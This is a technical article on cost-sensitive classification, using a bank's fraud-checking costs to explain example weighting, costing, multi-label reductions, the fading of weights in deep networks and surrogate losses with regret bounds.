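Training for accuracy is harmless if some available model labels every future case correctly and training finds it. A rule's excess cost over perfect labelling is the total weight of its mistakes, so a rule without mistakes has no excess cost, whatever the weights. (This assumes cost matrices that are reasonable in Elkan's sense, so it leaves out payments below $5.)

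This condition seldom holds for fraud, because the input does not determine the label. It can seem to hold when a large neural network makes no mistakes on its training data. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 10,000 images. They weighted the loss on the two classes by as much as 256 to 1 in either direction. The weights changed the networks' predictions early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data they had no clear relation to the share of test images that a network labelled as dogs.

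The networks still misclassified 15% to 20% of the test images. If mistaking a dog for a cat had been the more costly error, the costs would have mattered a great deal on new images, even though no training mistakes were left to trade off.

Results for linear models suggest why the weights stopped mattering. Once a model classifies every training case correctly, it can reduce log loss further by scaling up all its scores. As training continues, its boundary moves towards the one that leaves the widest gap between the two classes. The position of that widest-gap boundary depends on where the nearest cases lie, not on their weights. Byrd and Lipton found that a penalty on large parameters restored some of the weights' effect, but the result then also depended on the strength of the penalty.

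*Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) found the same fading effect in networks trained on the same image collection. It also tested simple models on classes that no straight line could separate, and found that the effect of the weights depended on whether the model had the right form for the data. Perfect accuracy on the training data therefore doesn't show that costs are irrelevant, and it can make them harder to introduce through weights.

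### When the threshold is one half and the stakes are equal

When all stakes are equal and the threshold is one half, the weighted error count is proportional to the error rate, so the rule that makes the fewest mistakes also has the lowest weighted error count. Flores and colleagues prove the equivalent statement for a stake of 1.

Maximizing accuracy means using a threshold of one half for every case. In the payment example the threshold is 5/A, which equals one half only for payments of $10. Flores and colleagues consider screening for prostate cancer, where a missed cancer may lead to death and a false alarm may lead to treatment that causes erectile dysfunction. Judging a screening rule by its accuracy amounts to treating that side effect as half as bad as death for every patient.

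Now suppose the threshold is one half for every case but the stakes differ. The best rule is still to choose the more likely label, so a model that finds this rule doesn't need the costs. An imperfect model will make some avoidable mistakes, and training for accuracy does nothing to make them less likely in the cases with the highest stakes. One model might make two such mistakes that cost $20 each, while another makes one that costs $3,000.

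Kang and Mussmann's experiments come close to this situation. Mistakes on clearer cases cost more, neither kind of mistake carries an extra cost, and the standard classifiers use a cutoff of one half. Ranking the results by error rate gave nearly the same order as ranking them by cost, with rank correlations of about 0.95 to 0.98. Weighting the training loss by cost had mixed effects. When the underlying image model was kept fixed, weighting reduced the cost-weighted error from 4.2% to 3.6% on photographs of turkeys with possible injuries, but raised it from 10.4% to 11.1% on photographs of plants. It changed little on the toxic comments and on blood-pressure data.

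Ignoring the costs did little harm there, probably partly because of how Kang and Mussmann define them. They assign a low cost to a mistake when the annotators disagree or a measurement lies near the cutoff, and classifiers tend to get these same cases wrong. This need not be true of payments, since a payment that is hard to classify can be for any amount.

### When good probabilities are enough

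The most useful condition for a bank holds even when both the stakes and the threshold vary between payments. The bank can leave costs out of training if it trains a flexible model to minimise a proper loss on ample data and then applies each payment's own threshold.

Kotłowski and Dembczyński give a short argument for this, which combines earlier results. Suppose the true risk is p, the model reports q and the threshold is c. The bank makes the wrong decision only if c lies between p and q. With a stake of 1, that decision costs an extra |p − c|, which cannot exceed |p − q|. For log loss, reporting q instead of p raises the average loss by at least 2(p − q)². Averaging over cases gives

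regret ≤ √(excess log loss / 2),

where the excess log loss is the model's average log loss minus the lowest possible average.

The original bound is for class-dependent costs, but the argument works for each input separately, so the threshold can vary from case to case. If the stakes also vary but never exceed B, multiplying the right-hand side by B gives a valid bound. Because the right-hand side does not depend on the thresholds, the regret falls to zero as the excess log loss does, for every set of thresholds, including ones the bank adopts after training.

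The bound is less helpful for a model that is merely good. If the excess log loss is 0.0002 and stakes go up to $1,000, the bound allows a regret of $10 per payment, which is more than the $5 per payment it would cost to check them all. The real regret may be far smaller, but the theorem doesn't show this.

"Ample data" is also harder to get when events are rare. Suppose a bank has records of 1,000 similar payments with a true fraud risk of 0.3%. It should expect three frauds, but about one time in five it will see five or more. Its estimate would then be at least 0.5%, high enough to justify checking $1,000 payments that should go through. A data set can contain hundreds of thousands of payments and still have few frauds of any particular kind.

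A restricted model class can also break the equivalence between cost-agnostic and cost-sensitive training, even with unlimited data, as Finocchiaro, Shah and Tambe (2025) show in *Contrasting Cost-Agnostic and Cost-Sensitive Losses under Limited Model Capacity via H-Consistency*.

Finally, a bank can have very accurate probabilities and still apply the wrong thresholds. If it mistakenly values a $1,000 payment at $100, it will let the payment through at a 3% risk, because it calculates an expected loss of $3 instead of $30. Bontempi's *Between accurate prediction and poor decision making* compares the effects of such errors with those of errors in the probabilities. Its model problem has two possible actions, with costs of 0.3 and 0.5 for the two kinds of mistake. In some configurations, typically where one outcome was much more likely than the other, errors in the costs alone raised the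 expected loss to about three times the optimum.

Bontempi also finds that the expected loss can be more sensitive to errors in the costs than to errors of the same size in the probabilities. That comparison depends on the unit of cost, because an error of 0.1 is large for a cost of 0.3 and negligible for a cost of 30. Bontempi's simpler finding, that wrong costs can lead to bad decisions even when the probabilities are accurate, holds for any unit.

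## Weighting training examples by the cost of misclassifying them

A bank can account for costs in training without a new learning algorithm. It weights each past payment by the cost of misclassifying it, which is A − 5 dollars for a fraud and $5 for a legitimate payment, and then trains an ordinary classifier on the weighted data. (This again leaves out payments below $5.) Zadrozny, Langford and Abe (2003) developed the idea in *Cost-Sensitive Learning by Cost-Proportionate Example Weighting*. The method is a reduction, meaning that it solves one learning problem with an algorithm built for another.

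### Expected cost as an error rate

Suppose each case is a triple (x, y, w), where w is the cost of misclassifying it. Let P be the distribution of these triples and W the average weight. Now define a second distribution, in which each case becomes more or less common in proportion to its weight:

P′(x, y, w) = (w/W)·P(x, y, w).

Dividing by W makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The expected cost of a classifier h is then

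E[w·1{h(x) ≠ y}] = Σ P(x, y, w)·w·1{h(x) ≠ y} = W·Σ P′(x, y, w)·1{h(x) ≠ y}.

The last sum is the error rate of h under the reweighted distribution P′, so the expected cost equals the average weight times that error rate. *Error-Correcting Tournaments* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Ravikumar, 2009) calls this the translation theorem and describes it as a folk theorem.

W is the same for every classifier, so the rule with the lowest error rate under P′ also has the lowest expected cost under P. Guarantees about error rate under P′ therefore give guarantees about expected cost under P. For example, if a learner's error rate under P′ is within one percentage point of the best linear rule's, its expected cost under P is within 0.01·W of the lowest that any linear rule can reach.

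In the earlier example with 10,000 payments, ten frauds of $2,000 have a weight of $1,995 each and the 9,990 legitimate payments have a weight of $5. The average weight is $6.99. Frauds make up 0.1% of the payments but 28.5% of the total weight, and the two models compare as follows:

| | Error rate | Error rate after reweighting | Cost of mistakes per payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (lets everything through) | 0.1% | 28.5% | $2.00 |
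| Model B (200 false alarms) | 2% | 1.4% | $0.10 |

The reweighted error rate ranks the models correctly and gives a much tighter guarantee on cost. With these payments, an ordinary error rate of 1% means mistakes could cost up to $2.04 per payment, if they include all ten frauds, while a reweighted error rate of 1% means they cost 7 cents per payment.

### Sampling in proportion to cost

Many algorithms can use the weights directly. Logistic regression, for instance, can multiply each case's log loss by its weight. An algorithm that accepts only unweighted examples needs a sample from P′ instead, and Zadrozny, Langford and Abe proposed a method called costing to produce one:

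1. Choose a number Z at least as large as the largest weight.
2. Go through the training cases, keeping each one with probability w/Z and discarding it otherwise.
3. Train an ordinary classifier on the cases that remain.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times with fresh random choices.
5. Label each new case by averaging the votes of all these classifiers.

The probability that a case is drawn and then kept in step 2 is proportional to P(x, y, w)·w, which is also how P′ is defined. The kept cases are therefore independent draws from P′, as the learner's guarantee requires.

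The samples can be very small. With Z set to 1,995 in the payment example, each contains all ten frauds and, on average, 25 of the 9,990 legitimate payments. A single classifier trained on about 35 payments would be unreliable, so the method repeats the process. Over 200 rounds, about 39% of the legitimate payments would appear in at least one sample.

A more obvious method is to draw 10,000 payments with replacement, choosing each with probability proportional to its weight. The result has the right proportions but contains about 285 copies of each fraud. A decision tree could isolate one fraudulent payment in a leaf and treat its copies as 285 separate frauds. Pruning would not remove that leaf, because pruning rules assume that the examples are independent. Testing on held-out data would not reveal the problem either if the bank made the copies before splitting the data, because copies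 of the same fraud would be in both the training and held-out sets. Drawing without replacement does not work either, because if the bank draws as many cases as it has, it gets the original data back.

Zadrozny, Langford and Abe tested costing on the charity donation data and on records of a catalogue company's customers. Each sample of the donation data contained only about 600 of the 95,412 training cases. One decision tree trained on one of these samples earned a little under $10,000 on the test data, while an average over 200 trees earned about $15,000. Trees trained on data sampled with replacement did much worse. The averaged result is close to the contest winner's $14,712 and to the best results of Zadrozny and Elkan's direct method, so these data do not show that either costing or the direct method is better. But costing does not require estimating a probability or the size of a gift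 for a new person, and training is fast because the samples are small.

### Several labels

With more than two decisions, a training case has a cost for each of them, and a single weight cannot express them all. Discarding the extra costs can prevent a classifier from learning the best choice. Langford and Beygelzimer (2005), in *Sensitive Error Correcting Output Codes*, give the example of choosing a route to drive. Suppose two roads usually take 20 minutes but take two hours on one day in five, never on the same day, while a third always takes 30 minutes. The third road is best on average, because each of the others averages 40 minutes. But it is never the fastest on any day, so it would never be the correct label in the training data for a classifier that predicts the fastest road.

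One remedy is to turn each case into several weighted examples, one for each label. The tutorial *Cost-sensitive Classification* (Lin, 2021) explains this method, which weights each label by the highest cost in the vector minus that label's own cost. In the earlier three-way fraud example, a stolen card costs the bank $500 if it does nothing, $10 if it replaces the card and $40 if it freezes the account, so the weights are 0, 490 and 460. Choosing "freeze" contradicts the other two labels, which have a total weight of 490, while choosing "replace" contradicts labels with a total weight of 460. The difference of 30 matches the $30 difference in cost, and the same is true of every other pair of choices.

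The training set now contains the same payment twice, labelled "replace" with weight 490 and "freeze" with weight 460. Lin warns that these contradictory labels usually make the new problem harder than the original. Comparing the decisions in pairs avoids the contradiction. For each pair, a binary classifier learns which decision is cheaper, and each case is weighted by the difference between the two costs. The stolen-card payment has a weight of only 30 in the comparison between "replace" and "freeze". A new case gets the label that wins the most comparisons, and its expected cost is at most twice the sum of the binary classifiers' expected costs.

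That bound is weak when the data are noisy, because even the best binary classifiers then have substantial costs. A bound on regret, which counts only avoidable mistakes, is more useful, but not every reduction has one. Suppose one label has a probability of 48% and two others have 26% each. If a binary classifier predicts for each label whether it is the correct one, even perfect classifiers will answer "no" all three times, because every label has a probability below 50%. Their answers therefore don't reveal which label is most likely. Langford and Beygelzimer use a similar example to show that an older method, error-correcting output codes, can fail for any choice of code.

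Their own method asks questions about costs instead. It works as follows:

1. Choose a collection of subsets of the labels, using a code in which any two labels are separated by at least half of the subsets.
2. For each subset and each fraction t between 0 and 1, train a binary classifier to answer whether the labels in the subset account for at least a fraction t of the case's total cost.
3. Weight each training case by the distance between the subset's cost and t times the total cost, so that near ties count for little.
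4. For a new case, use the share of fractions with the answer "yes" to estimate the subset's share of the expected total cost.
5. Combine these shares into an estimate for each label, and choose the label with the lowest one.

For the stolen card, the total cost is $550, of which doing nothing and freezing the account make up $540. If t is 0.3, the correct answer for this subset is "yes", with a weight of 540 − 0.3 × 550 = 375. The method needs many such questions, but a single classifier can answer them all if its inputs include the subset and the fraction. Costing can then convert the weighted examples into ordinary ones.

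If the resulting binary classifier has regret ε, the published bound on the regret of the final decisions is 4√(εZ), where Z is now the expected sum of a case's costs. This formula only makes sense if the costs have a fixed scale, because changing from dollars to cents multiplies the regret by 100 but the bound by only 10. When the costs add up to 1 on average, the bound is 4√ε, which falls to zero as ε does, but slowly. When ε is 0.01, the bound is still 0.4, or 40% of the average total cost.

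Beygelzimer and colleagues remove the square root with a filter tree, a knockout tournament among the labels. In the fraud example, doing nothing could first be matched against replacing the card, and the winner against freezing the account. A binary classifier decides each match, and the weight of a training case is again the difference between the two costs. A hijacked account has no weight in the first match because it costs $2,000 either way. Training starts with the first round, and later matches use only the labels that the earlier classifiers chose.

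For the payment with a 90% chance of being legitimate, a 6% chance of a stolen card and a 4% chance of a hijacked account, the expected weights in the first match are 0.9 × $10 = $9 for doing nothing and 0.06 × $490 = $29.40 for replacing the card. Replacing the card wins, but then loses to freezing the account by $28.80 to $78.40. The tournament therefore chooses freezing the account, which has the lowest expected cost.

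If every cost lies between 0 and 1 and there are k labels, the regret of a filter tree is at most εk/2, where ε is the average binary regret. With eight labels and an average binary regret of 0.01, the bound is 0.04. The bound grows with k because ε is an average over all the matches in the tournament. A high-cost label can win through a few wrong results on its own path, and in a large tree those barely change the average.

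These theorems take the binary regret as given and do not establish how much data a learner needs to make it small. Langford and Beygelzimer acknowledge that telling apart two arbitrary groups of labels may be much harder than recognising one label.

A combination of classifiers can perform better if the training weights change as training proceeds, rather than depending on cost alone. *Cost-sensitive Boosting with p-norm Loss Functions and its Applications* (Lozano and Abe, 2008) compares such a method with a version of costing for several labels. The method multiplies the cost of each wrong label by the share of votes that label currently receives, so later classifiers concentrate on the high-cost mistakes the combination is still making. It gave a lower average cost than costing on all eight public data sets tested. The difference was large on some (16 against 31 on image segments) and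 close to the margin of error on others. The costs in these tests were randomly generated and depended only on the labels, not on the individual case.

### When a few cases carry most of the weight

Very unequal weights make a large data set behave like a small one. If independent quantities have the same variance, their weighted average is as variable as a plain average of

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

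of them. This is the effective sample size. *Reconstructing and resampling* (2025), a guide for astronomers, traces it to the statistician Leslie Kish, who introduced it in 1965 to measure the precision lost through unequal weights. With equal weights it is simply the number of cases. With 100 cases of weight 1 and one case of weight 1,000, it is 1,100² / 1,000,100, or about 1.2.

Costing has the same problem. If it always keeps the heavy case, it must keep each of the others with a probability of 1 in 1,000, so about nine samples in ten contain only the heavy case. A classifier trained on such a sample can only learn to give every case the same label.

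In the payment example, the 10,000 payments have an effective sample size of 122. Adding one fraud of $200,000 reduces it to 1.8. Any details that happen to distinguish that payment, such as the shop or the hour, then influence the classifier more than everything else combined.

The formula is only a rule of thumb. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, argue that its usual derivation for simulations relies on so many approximations that the formula is hard to defend even as an estimate. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) warns that it is unreliable when the weights have a heavy tail, meaning that extremely large values are rare but not negligible. The formula uses the variance of the observed weights, so it can be too optimistic if the sample doesn't yet include a huge weight that would dominate that variance. For example, a bank that has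 never seen a $200,000 fraud would calculate an effective sample size of 122.

The translation theorem holds however large the weights are, as long as their average is finite. Guarantees for learning from a finite sample need a stronger condition. *Relative Deviation Learning Bounds and Generalization with Unbounded Loss Functions* (2013) proves such guarantees for unlimited losses, but only if the average of the loss raised to some power greater than 1 is finite. The bank could cap the weights at, say, $10,000 to make training more stable, but it would then be minimising a different cost, in which missing a $200,000 fraud is no worse than missing one of about $10,000.

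Overfitting to large costs also occurs in practice. Jan and colleagues report that cost-sensitive methods for several labels can become "paranoid" about big mistakes, and that on some easier tasks these methods had higher test costs than methods that ignored costs. They instead minimise a mixture of the cost and the error rate, which limits the influence of any one large cost. In their experiments, this gave similar or sometimes lower costs, with clearly fewer errors.

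### Why weights fade in deep networks

The example weights in the cat-and-dog experiment gradually lost their effect as training continued. To see how similar the networks were, Byrd and Lipton trained 17 sets of networks using different example weights and took a majority vote within each set. On average, 82% of the sets agreed on a test image. Networks that differed only in their random starting points agreed 78% of the time. The two figures are not strictly comparable because majority votes smooth out some randomness, but changing the weights clearly made little difference.

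In that experiment there was arguably nothing for the weights to change, since the right label for each picture is the same whatever a mistake costs. So Byrd and Lipton also gave 5% of the training images the wrong label. A clear picture of a cat then has a 5% chance of being labelled "dog", so if errors on images labelled "dog" cost more than 19 times as much as errors on images labelled "cat", the best rule is to call every image a dog. The networks instead memorised the wrong labels, and the weights still had little effect.

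The shape of log loss explains this. Let m be a case's score in the direction of its correct label. Once m is large, the log loss is close to e^(−m), so multiplying it by 256 has the same effect as reducing m by ln 256, or about 5.5. That reduction is large early in training, when scores are small, but negligible once they reach the hundreds. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) analysed this process mathematically in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* and found that, with common losses, the weights can change how quickly training converges but not the model it converges to.

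Weighting can keep its effect if the loss shrinks more slowly as the margin m grows. With a loss that shrinks like 1/m, a weight of 256 is equivalent to dividing m by 256, however large m becomes. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) proves that, with losses that shrink at a polynomial rate, the final linear classifier depends on the weights even when it makes no training mistakes. In its experiments, such losses also made weighting effective in neural networks.

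Changing the sample can affect a deep network's predictions when weighting does not. When Byrd and Lipton removed some of the images of one class, the networks labelled fewer test images as that class, and weights meant to correct the imbalance did not reverse this. Removing images changes which ones lie near the boundary, but weighting them does not. This suggests that costing, which discards cases, might influence a deep network more than the same weights in its loss, although the experiment did not test costs that vary from case to case.

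The effect of the weights also depends on how long training lasts. Byrd and Lipton also trained BERT, a language model, to recognise whether two sentences mean the same thing. With the most extreme weights, the share of pairs it labelled as paraphrases took more than 100 passes through the data to settle. Users normally train BERT for three or four passes, so weights can still have a strong effect in ordinary use.

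Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, explain what happens early in training. They trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with only 10. Without weights, the network learned to distinguish the two common digits from each other by step 40, the common digits from the rare ones by step 150, and the two rare digits from each other only at step 183. With weights inversely proportional to each digit's frequency, it had made balanced progress on all three distinctions by step 70.

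In a simplified mathematical model, the network learns distinctions between common classes about √R times faster than distinctions between rare ones, where R is the ratio of class sizes. Weighting each class by one over the square root of its frequency makes the speeds roughly equal, but the model converges to the same solution with or without the weights. These weights compensate for rarity rather than cost. For a bank, the result suggests that weighting could help a network learn about rare, expensive frauds sooner, but it doesn't show that a fully trained network would make the right trade-offs between mistakes.

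Many engineers now avoid retraining a large network and adjust only its last layer. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, show that weights still work there, because the last layer has fewer parameters than there are new training examples and usually cannot fit them all perfectly. But the best weight depends on the ratio δ of parameters to examples. They aim to minimise the error rate of whichever class does worse, and if the rare class makes up a share π of the data, its best weight relative to the common class is

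(1 − π)/π + ((1 − π)/π − 1)·δ/(2π − δ).

The first term is the ratio of the class sizes, which is the usual weight. When the rare class makes up 20% of the examples and the model has one parameter for every five examples, that ratio is 4, but the formula gives a weight of 7. If δ exceeds 2π, no weight is large enough to make the two error rates equal. The formula assumes squared loss and two classes with bell-shaped distributions and the same spread.

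In this setting, discarding common cases until the classes are equal in size does worse than weighting. If the class centres are four standard deviations apart, their formulas give an error rate of about 5.5% on each class with the weight of 7, and about 9.1% after discarding. Byrd and Lipton saw the reverse. Weighting does better here because a model that cannot fit all its data responds to weights and can make use of every example. When the task was to recognise straight hair in photographs of celebrities, Stromberg and colleagues found that the best weight rose as the number of retraining examples fell, as the formula predicts.

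## Loss functions built from the costs, and what they guarantee

The weighted count of mistakes is as hard to minimise directly as the ordinary count, so learners again use a surrogate, such as hinge loss multiplied by each case's weight. For some plausible surrogates, however, a low loss does not guarantee a low expected cost.

### Consistency and regret bounds

Let R(f) be the expected cost of deciding by the sign of a score f, and let R* be the lowest expected cost of any rule. For a surrogate loss L, let R_L(f) be the average loss of f and R_L* the lowest possible average. The surrogate is consistent for expected cost if, for every data distribution and every sequence of scores f₁, f₂, …,

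R_L(fₙ) → R_L* implies R(fₙ) → R*.

Consistency doesn't say how good the decisions are when the surrogate is close to its minimum but not at it. A regret bound does. It has the form

R(f) − R* ≤ θ(R_L(f) − R_L*),

where θ is a continuous, strictly increasing function with θ(0) = 0. The left side is the regret, and the quantity inside θ is the surrogate regret. A regret bound implies consistency, because θ shrinks to zero as the surrogate regret does. The earlier bound for log loss is an example, with θ(u) = √(u/2).

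Scott (2012) proves in *Calibrated asymmetric surrogate losses* that, for costs that depend only on the label, a regret bound exists exactly when scores on the wrong side of zero always have a higher average loss than the best score. Scott calls such losses classification-calibrated, which is a different idea from calibrated probabilities.

For convex losses, Scott (2018), in *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Classification with Label-Dependent Costs*, reduces this condition to a check of two slopes. Let L₊(t) and L₋(t) be the losses of a score t on a positive and a negative case. If a case is positive with probability p, the average loss has slope

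p·L₊′(0) + (1 − p)·L₋′(0)

at t = 0. A negative slope means that the best score is positive. Provided L₊′(0) is negative and L₋′(0) is positive, minimising the loss therefore leads to the label +1 when p exceeds

L₋′(0) / (L₋′(0) − L₊′(0)).

The loss is consistent if this number equals the decision threshold. Ordinary hinge loss has slopes of −1 and +1, which give one half. Multiplying its two parts by 995 and 5, the weights for a $1,000 payment, gives 5/1,000, or 0.5%, the correct threshold.

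### An outcome and a cut-off

*Surrogate Losses and Regret Bounds for Cost-Sensitive Classification with Example-Dependent Costs* (Scott, 2011) extends the theory to costs that vary from case to case. Each case has an input X and a real-valued outcome Z, and the task is to predict from X whether Z will exceed a fixed cut-off γ. A wrong prediction costs |Z − γ|. For the charity, Z is the size of a person's gift and γ is the $0.68 cost of a letter.

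The payment example fits as well. Let Z be the bank's loss if it lets the payment through, which is A for a fraud and 0 otherwise, and let the cut-off γ be $5, the price of a check. A missed fraud then costs A − 5 and a needless check costs 5, as before. Payments below $5 no longer need separate treatment. For a $3 fraud, Z is below the cut-off, so the bank should let the payment through, and checking it wastes $2.

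Let μ(x) be the average of Z among cases with input x. The best decision is to predict "above" when μ(x) is greater than γ, and the wrong decision raises the expected cost by |μ(x) − γ|. In the payment example, μ(x) is p(x)·A, so the rule is to check a payment when its expected fraud loss exceeds $5.

The generalised hinge loss is

L(z, t) = |z − γ|·max(0, 1 − sign(z − γ)·t),

which is hinge loss weighted by the cost of a mistake. Earlier researchers had already trained support vector machines with it, and Scott supplied the missing guarantee.

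A $1,000 payment with a 3% risk of fraud shows how the guarantee works. For scores between −1 and +1, the average loss is

0.03 × 995 × (1 − t) + 0.97 × 5 × (1 + t) = 34.70 − 25t.

The average loss is lowest at t = +1, where it equals $9.70, so training favours a check. (Unweighted hinge loss would be lowest at t = −1.) The payment goes through only if the score is zero or below, where the average loss is at least $34.70. That is at least $25 above the minimum, and $25 is also the regret of letting this payment through.

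The same holds at every input. A wrong decision always adds at least as much to the hinge loss as it does to the expected cost, and averaging over inputs gives

R(f) − R* ≤ R_L(f) − R_L*.

If the weighted hinge loss is within ten cents per payment of its minimum, the regret is at most ten cents per payment. Unlike the bound for log loss, this one doesn't require a limit on the stakes. But the bank still can't recover probabilities from the scores, so it would have to retrain if the price of a check changed.

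### What smoother losses require

Scott's general condition concerns the unweighted form of the loss. Suppose a case is positive with probability q, and let H(q) be the smallest increase in average loss that results from putting the score on the wrong side of zero. The condition is that, for some c > 0 and s ≥ 1,

|q − ½|ˢ ≤ cˢ·H(q) for every q.

Hinge loss satisfies the condition with s = 1. Any loss with s = 1 has a regret of at most 2c times its surrogate regret, for any distribution of costs. Squared error, exponential loss and log loss satisfy the condition only with s = 2, because they are nearly flat around their minimum when q is close to one half, and they need a further assumption about the outcomes.

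Squared error, (1 − yt)², shows why. In its weighted form, a wrong decision at x adds at least

(μ(x) − γ)² / w(x)

to the average loss, where w(x) is the average of |Z − γ| at x. Consider two loans, with Z as the lender's profit and a cut-off of zero. The first is equally likely to earn $20 or lose $10. The second is equally likely to earn $10,010 or lose $10,000. Refusing either one forgoes an average profit of $5, but this mistake adds $1.67 to the surrogate for the first loan and only a quarter of a cent for the second. If the amounts at stake had no limit, a surrogate regret near zero could accompany a regret of $5 per loan.

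Scott therefore assumes that outcomes are rarely far from their average. In one version of this assumption, the probability that Z is at least t away from μ(x) must be below C/t^β for some β > 1, which holds with β = 2 if the variance is bounded. The other version requires large deviations to be about as rare as under a normal distribution, which holds whenever outcomes stay within fixed limits. For losses with s = 2 and a small surrogate regret u, the second version bounds the regret by a constant times √u. The first, with β = 2, gives a weaker bound, a constant times the cube root of u.

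A more direct calculation gives the square root in both cases. Suppose the average distance between Z and μ(x) is at most M at every input. Then w(x) is at most |μ(x) − γ| + M, and for squared error the overall regret r satisfies

r² / (r + M) ≤ u.

When u is small, r is at most about √(M·u). If M is $100 and the surrogate regret is one cent, this bound allows a regret of about $1, while the hinge bound allows only one cent. These figures compare the guarantees and don't show how trained models perform.

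The guarantee improves if few cases lie close to the cut-off. It is best when none lie within some fixed distance of it, for instance when no payment has an expected fraud loss between $4 and $6. If large deviations are also rare enough, the regret is again at most proportional to the surrogate regret.

In a related result, Babii and colleagues show that when the cost is a bounded function of the input and the label, weighting logistic regression or another standard method by that cost is enough to approach the best decisions. Scott's framework also allows the cost to be uncertain once the input and label are known, as with the size of a donor's gift.

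### Giving the two labels different margins

Weights on hinge loss, like those on log loss, can lose their effect when a model separates the training classes perfectly. A support vector machine then puts its boundary midway between the classes. Masnadi-Shirazi, Vasconcelos and Iranmehr (2012), in *Cost-sensitive Support Vector Machines*, address this by requiring a wider margin for the label that is more expensive to miss. If a miss costs C₊ and a false alarm costs C₋, their loss for a score t is

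C₊·max(0, 1 − t) for a positive case,

max(0, 1 + (2C₋ − 1)·t) for a negative case.

The costs must satisfy C₋ ≥ 1 and C₊ ≥ 2C₋ − 1. With C₊ = 4 and C₋ = 2, a positive case has no loss once its score reaches 1, and a negative case has none once its score falls to −1/3. The boundary therefore lies closer to the negative cases.

Masnadi-Shirazi and colleagues state that minimising this loss leads to the best cost-sensitive decisions, but the loss fails the slope test. With costs of 4 and 2, the decision threshold should be 2/6, or 33%. The slopes at zero are −4 and 3, so the loss has a threshold of 3/7, or 43%. If a case has a 40% probability of being positive, calling it negative has an expected cost of 1.6 and calling it positive has an expected cost of 1.2, yet the average loss is lowest at a score of −1/3, which labels the case negative.

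The error comes from using a general recipe that requires an invertible function from probabilities to scores, when the hinge version's function takes only the values +1 and −1. If these were the only possible scores, minimising the loss would lead to the lower-cost decision. But a score of −1/3 removes all loss on negative cases and is penalised less than −1 on positive ones, so the loss understates the cost of negative decisions. The loss passes the slope test only when C₋ is 1, which makes it the ordinary weighted hinge loss.

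The idea of uneven margins can be saved. Scott shows that the loss on negative cases should be

(C₋/k)·max(0, 1 + k·t),

where any positive k may set the margin. Its slope at zero is always C₋, so the threshold stays correct. For costs of 4 and 2 with a margin of 1/3, this means using a slope of 2 for the negative cases instead of 3.

The version for individual costs puts each case's own cost into the original formula, which also makes the threshold depend on the currency unit. Suppose failing to write to a donor costs $15 and a wasted letter costs $0.68. The correct threshold is 4.3%, but the formula gives 2.3% if the costs are in dollars and 8.3% if they are in cents.

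On the charity data, Masnadi-Shirazi and colleagues instead tuned the relative width of the margins and settled on 0.97, which makes them nearly equal. Their method earned $14,205, compared with $14,008 for a support vector machine with the weighted hinge loss. By Zadrozny and Elkan's analysis of these data, a difference of $197 is far too small to be statistically significant.

### A separate proper loss for each case

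A hinge loss built from the costs gives decisions but no probabilities. Hepburn, McConville and colleagues (2018), in *Proper Losses for Learning with Example-Dependent Costs*, keep the probabilities but change where the loss penalizes errors in them most. Every proper loss, including log loss, is a weighted sum of the costs of decisions over all possible thresholds. Log loss uses the same weights for every case. Hepburn and colleagues give each training case its own weights, concentrated near the threshold that will matter for that case.

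If a miss costs a and a false alarm costs b, they start from the function

φ(q) = [(a·q)ⁿ + (b·(1 − q))ⁿ]^(1/n) − a·q − b·(1 − q),

where q is the predicted probability. The second derivative of φ at a given probability is the weight on that threshold. As n grows, the weight gathers at b/(a + b), the decision threshold for the case, and the loss approaches the actual cost of the decision. (The printed formula has a and b the other way round, which would centre the weight at a/(a + b).) A large n therefore gives a closer match to cost but a loss that is harder to minimise, because it becomes a step function in the limit.

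Each of these losses is proper for every n, and so is their sum, provided that the cost matrix carries no information about the label beyond what is in x. If the model class includes the true probabilities and there is enough data, the choice among proper losses makes no difference. The argument for tailoring the loss applies to models that can't represent the true probabilities and so have to be inaccurate somewhere.

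Hepburn and colleagues illustrate this with 8,000 artificial points whose probabilities are too complicated for the simple model they fit. The costs of the two mistakes are 3 and 7 in one half of the plane and 7 and 3 in the other. As n rises from 2 to 8, the boundary from the tailored loss turns towards the best one, while the boundary from a loss based on the average costs barely changes.

They also trained neural networks on the German credit data and on songs from 13 genres. The cost of a wrong genre was its distance from the right one in a tree of genres, and popular songs counted for more. The total costs on test data, averaged over five random splits for credit and three for music, were:

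| Training loss | Credit | Music |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 6.85 | 586 |
| Log loss weighted by class costs | 3.41 | 572 |
| Log loss weighted by individual costs | 3.95 | 576 |
| Proper loss built from class costs | 4.19 | 581 |
| Proper loss built from individual costs | 2.06 | 556 |

The tailored loss had the lowest cost on both tasks, though on music its cost was only 5% lower than log loss's. It correctly classified 43% of the most popular tenth of songs, compared with 38% for log loss, but its accuracy on all songs was one percentage point lower.

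The credit result is larger but harder to interpret. Standard deviations across the splits were substantial, at 0.35 for the tailored loss and 1.13 for log loss with class costs. The costs are also odd, because Hepburn and colleagues charge 5% compound interest for every period of the loan. This generally makes refusing a good customer more expensive than lending to a bad one, the reverse of the published matrix. They also don't say whether the network trained with log loss used each applicant's own threshold. If it chose the more probable label instead, some of the improvement may be due to the threshold.

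The music experiment also tested different values of n. The total cost was 581 at n = 2, 556 at 2.15, 570 at 3 and 593 at 4, so the loss closest to the true cost, n = 4, did worst. These seem to be costs on the test songs, and choosing 2.15 because it had the lowest cost on them would make the method look better than it would on new songs.

### Consistent for which target?

In *Balancing the Scales*, Cortes, Mao and colleagues (2025) prove that cost-sensitive methods are not Bayes-consistent with respect to the 0-1 loss. Bayes-consistency is consistency in the sense defined above, with all possible rules allowed, for a particular target loss. The theorem states that if the two kinds of mistake have different weights, minimising the weighted error count need not minimise the error rate. This is compatible with Scott's theorems, which concern a different target loss.

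This must be true because the two targets require different decisions. For the $1,000 payment with a 3% risk of fraud, the rule with the lowest expected cost checks the payment, even though that decision is an error 97% of the time. The rule with the lowest error rate lets it through. A single loss can't lead to both decisions, so it can't be consistent for both expected cost and the error rate.

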